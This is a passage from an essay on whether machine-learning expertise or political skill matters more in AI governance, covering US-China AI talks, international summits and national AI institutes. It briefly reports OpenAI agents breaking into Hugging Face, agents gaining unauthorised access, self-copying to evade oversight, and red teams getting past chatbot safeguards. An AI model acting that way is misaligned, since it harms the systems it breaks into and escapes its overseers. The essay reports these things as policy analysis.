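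His first fear has some basis. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement, and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He said he regretted the wording. This was a failure of political judgement that a doctorate in machine learning would not have prevented.

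On the second point, an experiment is partly reassuring. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, found that people shown headlines about AI catastrophe stayed at least as worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. But a survey can't test Leicht's worry, which is about what happens when legislators start cutting clauses.

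The 99–1 vote supports McCoy's argument, because AI safety advocates could not have removed that clause by themselves. The vote is much weaker evidence that the same groups could pass a law. Governors, musicians and child-safety campaigners could all oppose a ban without agreeing on what should replace it. To pass a testing law, they would have to agree on its wording, and each group would be tempted to trade away the parts it cared about least. The clause on testing models before release might well be dropped first, unless a negotiator understood what it was for.

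## Diplomacy between governments

No government has to sign an international agreement it dislikes. Diplomats working on AI have to open a channel for talks, find wording both sides can accept, and sometimes agree on technical terms precise enough for officials to act on. Talks between the United States and China suggest that ML skill matters mainly for the technical terms.

### Opening a channel

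American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) names two leaders of the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Commerce Department officials also attended. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*. It included officials from China's science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

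The meeting produced "no agreement or material outcome", according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Neither government blamed staffing in its account of the meeting. Yang, a diplomat who specialised in the United States, faced American technology officials, but the Chinese delegation included more technical ministries than the American one. Agency names are weak evidence of skill, because an official from a science ministry may never have trained a model.

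The United States and China also disagreed on substance. The United States complained about China's misuse of AI, and China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. Including more engineers in the talks would not have made either government give way.

In September 2026 the two governments tried again, this time as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and American Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who both work mainly on economic policy, led the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports.

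So economic officials got further than technology officials had. Two meetings are a small sample, and the summer's incidents had given the economic officials an obvious shared problem. Still, opening a channel does not seem to require ML expertise.

### Agreeing on words

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Reaching this agreement took almost no ML knowledge. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, and the hard part was getting China to accept it. An ML adviser could have warned that a leader may keep formal control while relying on a model to choose which warnings he sees, but the two presidents stated only a principle and left out such details.

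The 2026 talks raised the question of what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that he and Xi had agreed on his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording". A Chinese spokesman continued to call the talks the "artificial intelligence" dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

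An ML researcher might object to calling the whole technology "superintelligence", because the word usually means a system far more capable than people. A diplomat would probably not object, because the two governments can hold the same dialogue while using different names.

Loose wording causes more trouble when a promise depends on it. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he said the agreement covered any "major military operation". A ship's automatic defence against an incoming missile would fall under the first description but probably not the second.

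VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the understanding also did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

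A good treaty lawyer would notice all of this, and military officers could then say which operations count as major. Machine learning expertise becomes useful when negotiators ask how much a human has to do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Someone who knows how models fail could help design a check that requires more of the human than pressing "approve".

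### Settling when to call

The incident channel needs more exact terms. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He expects this work to need dedicated technical staff.

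Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. The breach of Hugging Face would fit Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's.

A low threshold could overwhelm the channel. If American companies ran a million agent sessions a day and one in 100,000 broke into a computer system, Washington would have to call Beijing ten times a day. Choosing a sensible threshold requires estimating the real rate, which means deciding which log entries show a break-in and which show a harmless error. Hands-on ML skill and security engineering may be decisive in telling them apart.

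Deadlines are easier for a generalist to handle. By OpenAI's account, its agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July, but the company did not establish that they were probably responsible until 20 July. OpenAI could not have obeyed a rule requiring notice within 24 hours of an attack. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have let it wait until 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. A lawyer can see this difference, but would need an engineer to explain what monitoring could have led to an earlier discovery.

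The governments planned to take up such questions in November. 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, predicted that they would discuss how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what to do if a country failed to report one. Bessent expected the two sides to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

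Sharing tests is dangerous because hacking exercises can also be used to train a model to hack. ML and security experts would have to work out how much a government could reveal about a test without handing over the exercises.

UDN gave 27 November as the date of this round. Neither government appears to have published its results or said who attended. Ten days before the planned date, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. If he is right, better technical staff would improve the channel but would not get the governments to agree to much more.

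### From Bletchley to Delhi

We can compare technical evidence with diplomatic language across several years of international AI summits. At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments commissioned a scientific assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel.

| Summit | Scientific report available | Official outcome |
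|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | None yet | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Interim report | 27 countries and the EU planned work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | First full report | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Second full report | A declaration focused on adoption and development, which the United States endorsed |

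Technical work probably helped most in Seoul. Ministers listed AI abilities that could create severe risks, including helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight through unauthorized self-copying. Diplomats probably wouldn't have thought of the second example on their own. But researchers were already discussing these dangers, so the list can't be credited entirely to the interim report.

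After that, the scientific reports became fuller, while the official texts moved away from the subject of the reports. Host governments had other priorities. France wanted to promote its own AI industry, and AI Now Institute (2026), a research group critical of large technology companies, recalls President Macron "chest-thumping about France's champions". India replaced "safety" with "impact" in the title and organised its summit around people, planet and progress. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) examines this framing. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the result as a shift from safety towards spreading AI and using it for development.

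The term "AI sovereignty" made agreement in Delhi easier because it was vague. India meant home-grown capability. France meant independence from concentrated technological power, while the United States meant buying American technology and running it under local control, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. A precise definition would have forced at least one of them to object.

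### What delegates did not want to hear

*The Moving and the Still*, Dean Ball's report from Delhi in Hyperdimensional, is the best evidence that some of the resistance does not come from a lack of facts. Ball paraphrases claims that people there seemed to treat as obvious: progress at the frontier was levelling off, small models were catching up quickly, and the countries that spread modest AI systems fastest would win. Researchers can test the first two claims, so better measurement might help a little.

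Ball thinks his listeners understood the argument for powerful AI but rejected it partly because accepting it would upset their national plans and shift attention to fields where America is strong. Another benchmark from California would do little to change their minds, and might strengthen their suspicion that AGI is an American imperialist idea.

Ball is an American who came to Delhi to promote a report on this subject with Anton Leicht, so he may have met more suspicion than an Indian or Kenyan scientist would have. Segerie gives a different account in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He claims that most summit organisers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, though he accepts that some had one and dismissed it. More briefings would help if Segerie is right, but if Ball is right, each country also needs a reason to care that doesn't depend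 on trusting American companies. Finding one takes diplomatic skill and local knowledge.

### Cooperation between testers

Specialists have the main role in cooperation between national AI institutes. The institutes' network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later dropped "safety" from its name. In joint tests, several members examine the same models and compare methods.

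Singapore's institute led one such exercise in 2025, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested whether the safeguards of two openly available models worked equally well in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The teams used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Another AI model graded the answers, and people checked them.

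The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic grader both varied with the language and the type of harm. A government relying on the grader alone could therefore mistake a grading error for a safety problem, or miss a real problem. The teams also found that they needed culturally adapted translations and clearer instructions for human graders.

Small differences between languages should be interpreted cautiously. If the prompts were spread evenly, each language had roughly 120 for each type of harm. For a safeguard that worked 90% of the time, the measured success rate would then have a standard error of nearly three percentage points.

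The exercise needed an engineer to run the models and test the grader, and it also needed native speakers. Diplomats had little to do because nobody was negotiating a commitment. Their work came earlier, when governments decided who could join the network. China, whose cooperation Washington finds hardest to get, was not a founding member, so even this easy technical cooperation began without it.

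### When experts change what states want

In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas offered a theory of how specialists might influence governments as well as carry out their agreements. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. When governments face a problem they don't understand, they turn to these experts for advice. If members of the same network advise several governments, those governments may start to see their own interests in similar ways.

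Haas tested the idea on the agreements to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Haas traced how atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials brought this explanation into the American government and the UN Environment Programme, and he credited them with much of the push for controls. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, after stronger evidence had linked CFCs to the hole over Antarctica, they agreed to phase them out.

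Others give the scientists less credit. Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) argues that the science was too uncertain in 1987 to dictate a policy, and that people who could translate and frame it for policymakers had a lot of influence. Commercial interests also mattered, because American manufacturers already faced pressure at home and preferred international rules that would also bind their European competitors. By the end, both the scientists and these companies favored international rules, so we can't tell from this case how much the scientists would have achieved alone.

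AI has the beginnings of such a community. In March 2024 the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, Bengio and others met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. The Geneva talks two months later still produced nothing. AI researchers also disagree far more about the size of the danger than atmospheric scientists did by 1990, which weakens the shared belief about cause and effect that Haas's theory requires. Technical research could narrow that disagreement. But the US and Chinese governments both expect more powerful AI to make them richer and stronger, whereas governments had little reason to want more CFCs once substitutes were available.

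## Whether each side can borrow or learn the other's skill

An engineer who can tell a break-in from a harmless error in a log file might also become a good negotiator with a few years' practice. Whether she should spend those years learning to negotiate depends partly on the work she would give up. Economists call this reasoning comparative advantage.

### What a researcher's year costs

Suppose that one year of each person's time can produce the following amounts of work. (The numbers are invented.)

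| Person | Evaluation work | Or coalition work | Evaluation work given up per unit of coalition work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Generalist | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

The researcher is better at both jobs, but she gives up 2.5 units of evaluation work for each unit of coalition work, while the generalist gives up only a third of a unit. She should therefore build coalitions only if a unit of coalition work is worth more than 2.5 units of evaluation work. If it is worth less than a third of a unit, the generalist should do evaluation work too. Between those values, the researcher should do evaluation work and the generalist should build coalitions.

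The price depends on how much of each kind of work people already do. Tests achieve little if no law requires them, and a law that requires tests achieves little without good ones. A crude formula for this is

progress = √(E × C)

where *E* and *C* are the total units of evaluation and coalition work. One more unit of coalition work is then worth *E*/*C* units of evaluation work.

With 10 researchers and 20 generalists, *E* is 100, *C* is 60 and the price is about 1.7, so nobody should switch. With 30 researchers and the same 20 generalists, the price is 5. Researchers should then switch until it falls to 2.5, which takes seven or eight of them. But this raises progress by only about 6%, from 134 to 142. Hiring eight more generalists instead, if they are available, would raise it to 159.

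The researcher's figure of 4 units also depends on her already having the contacts. If she manages only one unit in her first year, she gives up ten units of evaluation work to produce it.

The comparison changes if alignment research comes to need fewer people. Suppose one more alignment researcher would add only two units of useful research a year. She would then give up half a unit of research for each unit of coalition work, and should probably move. But this holds only for someone good at coalition work. A researcher who could do only half a unit of it a year would still give up four units of research for each unit of coalition work.

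### How governments have obtained ML skill

Britain has hired on the largest scale. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, reports that the UK AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees, though the institute itself says it has more than 100 technical staff alone. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million.

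To recruit technical staff, the government made exceptions to its usual pay and nationality rules. A job advertisement copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* offers a base salary of £68,770 plus a "technical talent allowance" of up to £76,230, so more than half of the maximum £145,000 falls outside the normal pay scale. According to AISI's *Careers*, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, while non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service requirements. This suggests that the British government had more trouble finding ML skill than policy skill, as one would expect in a civil service with so many generalists. Even with the higher pay, many of the technical staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

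UK AISI does its most sensitive testing itself. Its red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. It also published findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. This work requires early access to models, which companies give to few outsiders. The institute funds other research elsewhere, and it announced that by February 2026 its Alignment Project had chosen 60 outside projects and raised a total of £27 million.

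Keeping people is harder. The careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving as the former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. In September 2026 Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant relays a Financial Times report that several staff had gone on sick leave with stress and that tight schedules for testing unreleased models had hurt morale. These cases don't establish a turnover rate, and some staff always meant to do a short "tour of duty".

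Leung's career is also a small piece of evidence that people from governance can lead engineers, which is different from doing engineers' work. She led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer.

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and gets about $10 million a year, roughly a ninth of the British budget. Lawfare cites a warning from Lynne Parker, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, that private laboratories lure many experts away from government with much higher pay.

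Politics has hurt CAISI at least as much as pay has, and better engineers could not have prevented the harm. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, and described its AI institute, since renamed CAISI, as gutted. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, then replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished joining (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall resigned after three months. A department official told Axios that the appointment was always temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). NIST's own director, a former engineering dean, took over for the time being. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office raised reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results.

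The centre now calls itself CAISSI, with an extra S for "super intelligence". It has small teams and hires only American citizens, according to NIST, so it recruits from a much smaller pool than Britain does. Its in-house work, NIST says, includes checking whether AI models grade answers reliably and whether benchmarks are statistically valid. Much of this needs statisticians as well as ML engineers.

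The EU borrows more. In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. That year the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety, covering risks such as weapons, hacking and loss of control. Segerie mentions in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that CeSIA is helping the AI Office develop tests for harmful manipulation. The Office can also call on its Scientific Panel.

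Buying technical work can make sense when a government can't match private pay. 80,000 Hours says that governments often use private auditors because that is the best way to find people with the right expertise. But someone in government still has to judge the contractor's work. You can't tell from a test score alone whether elicitation was poor, so an office that buys all its evaluations needs at least a few people who could run one themselves.

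### Lending researchers to Congress

Governments can also borrow expertise for a few hours at a time. *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of this approach with about a hundred congressional offices and some 200 researchers on child and family policy. The researchers running the trial randomly assigned both groups so they could measure the programme's effects on each.

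The programme's staff asked each participating office what it was working on and what it needed to know. They trained the researchers to deal with legislators, matched them to the offices' requests and helped them respond quickly. The researchers might brief an aide, summarise the evidence on a question or comment on a plan.

Offices in the programme later introduced 23% more bills that drew on research evidence than the control offices. Their staff also valued research more as a way to understand an issue. The participating researchers reported knowing more about policy and engaging with it more.

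This is good evidence that legislators can borrow expertise easily, and it is better than the testimony that usually supports such claims. But the outcome measured was the wording of bills, most of which never become law, and a bill that mentions research isn't necessarily better. Child policy also has decades of studies to draw on, whereas an aide who asks experts how to test an AI agent may get a different answer from each.

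The trial also combined the researchers' knowledge with the work of go-betweens, who found out what each office wanted, chose a suitable researcher and kept both sides talking. Crowley and colleagues can't separate the value of the two, because no group of offices got one without the other. An AI version would need the same kind of go-betweens, who would have to be literate in ML and good with congressional staff, but it would not require the researchers to become lobbyists.

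### Experts against generalist forecasters

Policymakers need to know what AI will be able to do when a law takes effect, and ML experts might be expected to predict this best. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit, has compared specialists' forecasts with those of "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-term questions about politics and economics.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts, in AI and other fields, and 89 superforecasters. They forecast alone, then in teams, and tried to persuade one another. They remained far apart on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert put the chance at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

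Nobody can score that forecast yet, but FRI has scored many of the shorter-term ones. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the two groups on 38 resolved questions. The experts did better on AI progress, giving the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 24.6%, against the superforecasters' 9.7%. Experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

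So expertise helped, but not enough to make the experts reliable. A minister who planned around the experts' date would have been five years late instead of ten. Four benchmarks are also a small sample, and progress on all four was faster than forecast, so anyone who was simply more optimistic about AI would have scored better on each.

The same problem appeared in biology, where testing AI models revealed more than forecasts by either specialists or superforecasters. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), FRI asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters when a model would match a team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Both groups typically expected this to happen in 2030 or later, but when researchers ran the test, a model available in 2025 already matched the team.

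By 2026 the superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than the experts did. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts, using a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives before 2100. The reversal is weak evidence that a capable generalist can follow AI progress about as well as a specialist, because the people and the question were different from those in the earlier forecasts.

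Generalists seem to borrow facts more easily than a way of seeing the problem. In an earlier project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), FRI had 11 people who worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spend eight weeks reading each other's arguments and questioning experts. The worried group's median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. If eight weeks of careful discussion moved volunteers so little, a technical adviser probably can't pass on much of her worry in a briefing, even if the official understands everything she says.

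### Which skill is scarcer

Comparative advantage depends on scarcity, and people who say a skill is scarce tend to be recruiting for it. 80,000 Hours, which encourages technical people to enter governance, says that such people are "badly undersupplied" there and that policy organisations have far more open roles than qualified candidates.

Several posts in 2026 claimed the opposite about AI safety organisations, saying that they were most short of generalists. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. Two organisations recruiting for a new programme to train generalists counted only about 300 places for people in other kinds of work.

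That is a ratio of seven or eight to one, but the ratio alone is weak evidence of scarcity. The same two organisations estimated that a few thousand people do AI safety research and a few hundred do the other work, so training places are in roughly the same proportion as jobs. Their account of hiring is better evidence. They had heard that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five who meet the core requirements.

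Those requirements include commitment to the cause and a good knowledge of AI safety. Employers who drop them when hiring an accountant or a lawyer can recruit from the ordinary labour market, as many already do, so some of the shortage may come from employers' own hiring criteria. The word "generalist" is misleading here because it mostly means programme managers, chiefs of staff and people who run organisations, and a good chief of staff may be no better than an engineer at winning votes in the Senate.

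*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a post by someone new to the field, found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships for policy work, with perhaps several hundred graduates a year. At least a few left places empty despite having plenty of applicants, possibly because too few applicants were good enough.

Another group interviewed people at eight AI safety organisations about whether outsiders can learn the field. Several said that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, but that professional judgement and outside contacts take years to build. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety background to deal with outside institutions, and the hire soon became very effective. The interviewers were themselves generalists trying to enter the field, which they declared as a source of bias. Interviewees disagreed about research managers, and one insisted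 that a strong project manager who didn't know the research would struggle.

Even if the claim is true, it compares the easiest part of one skill with the hardest part of the other. In weeks, a professional can gain at best ML literacy, which isn't enough to debug a failed training run or notice that a model has cheated. An engineer can likewise learn in weeks how a bill moves through committee, but not which committee chairs keep their promises. A fair comparison would be between years of running experiments and years of running campaigns, and nobody seems to have made one.

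Political judgement may also not always take so long to learn. A grantmaker quoted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argued that feedback in policy work is so slow and weak that even experienced advocates learn little about which of their actions worked. The grantmaker had started grantmaking early in their career, and so had an interest in the argument. An engineer often finds out the same day that her code has failed, while a lobbyist may never know whether a meeting changed a vote. Weak feedback makes political skill harder to learn from experience, so experience is also weaker evidence of skill. Contacts still take years to build, because people can't earn a senator's trust by studying.

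80,000 Hours thinks some technical people can quickly become credible voices in Washington by publishing one substantial and widely read analysis, for example on export controls. Policy jobs also often require living in Washington or Brussels, holding the right citizenship or having a law or policy degree. An Indian engineer in London could join the British institute's red team much more easily than she could join a congressional staff.

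### What AI systems do to both skills

AI systems now do much of the engineering that once required hands-on ML skill. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This is the company's own figure, and it counts code rather than decisions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) examined agents' decisions by giving them unpublished research questions from two machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

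Two cases can't settle much, but they suggest that writing the code for an evaluation will become easy before judging the evaluation does. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly reports that AI is increasing demand for senior researchers and reducing it for junior ones. This could cause trouble later, because people have usually gained judgement by doing junior work.

Whether researchers should then move into politics depends on how AI helps them. In the earlier example with 10 researchers and 20 generalists, suppose AI tools make each researcher four times as productive. Evaluation work rises from 100 units to 400, and a unit of coalition work becomes worth about 6.7 units of evaluation work. But a researcher would now have to give up 10 units of evaluation work to produce one unit of coalition work, so she should stay in research.

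Suppose instead that AI systems produce 300 units of research on their own and each researcher still adds only 10. The total is again 400, and a unit of coalition work is again worth 6.7 units of research. But a researcher still gives up only 2.5 units of research to produce one, so all ten should switch to coalition work. People who expect AI to automate research tend to have this second case in mind, while the results from Kirgis and colleagues look more like the first, at least for senior researchers.

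AI could also make generalists more independent of advisers. A legislative aide can give a model her draft and ask how a company might evade it, which partly solves the problem of not knowing what to ask. Asking a model probably already works well for published facts, such as how little compute fine-tuning takes. Using one to judge an evaluation is riskier, because a generalist can't easily tell a good technical answer from a plausible bad one. The company that built the model might also be subject to the rule she is asking about.

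Segerie expects political work to be harder to automate because he thinks agreement is "a human process". He observes that people ignore forecasters with good records when they raise the alarm, so better forecasts from a machine wouldn't persuade them either.

If Segerie means that machines can't change minds, he is probably wrong. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from AISI and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The Indian Express mentions an earlier AISI study in which chatbots swung people's political opinions.

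But changing one person's mind is only part of what a coalition-builder does. Marsha Blackburn abandoned her deal with Ted Cruz because she had to answer to musicians and child-safety groups in her own state, not because a stranger had a better argument. Her colleagues also had to believe that she would keep her word. A model can draft a compromise and predict who will object to it, but it can't yet promise a senator that 40 attorneys general will support her, because only they can make that promise.

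Personal contact may become more valuable as AI makes persuasive writing easier to produce. AI safety employers already complain that written applications no longer show who is serious, because applicants can use AI to produce so many good ones. A congressional office that receives ten thousand eloquent letters will have the same difficulty, and is likely to rely more on people it already knows. Nvidia and its critics could both send those letters, so the side with trusted friends in the office would keep its advantage.
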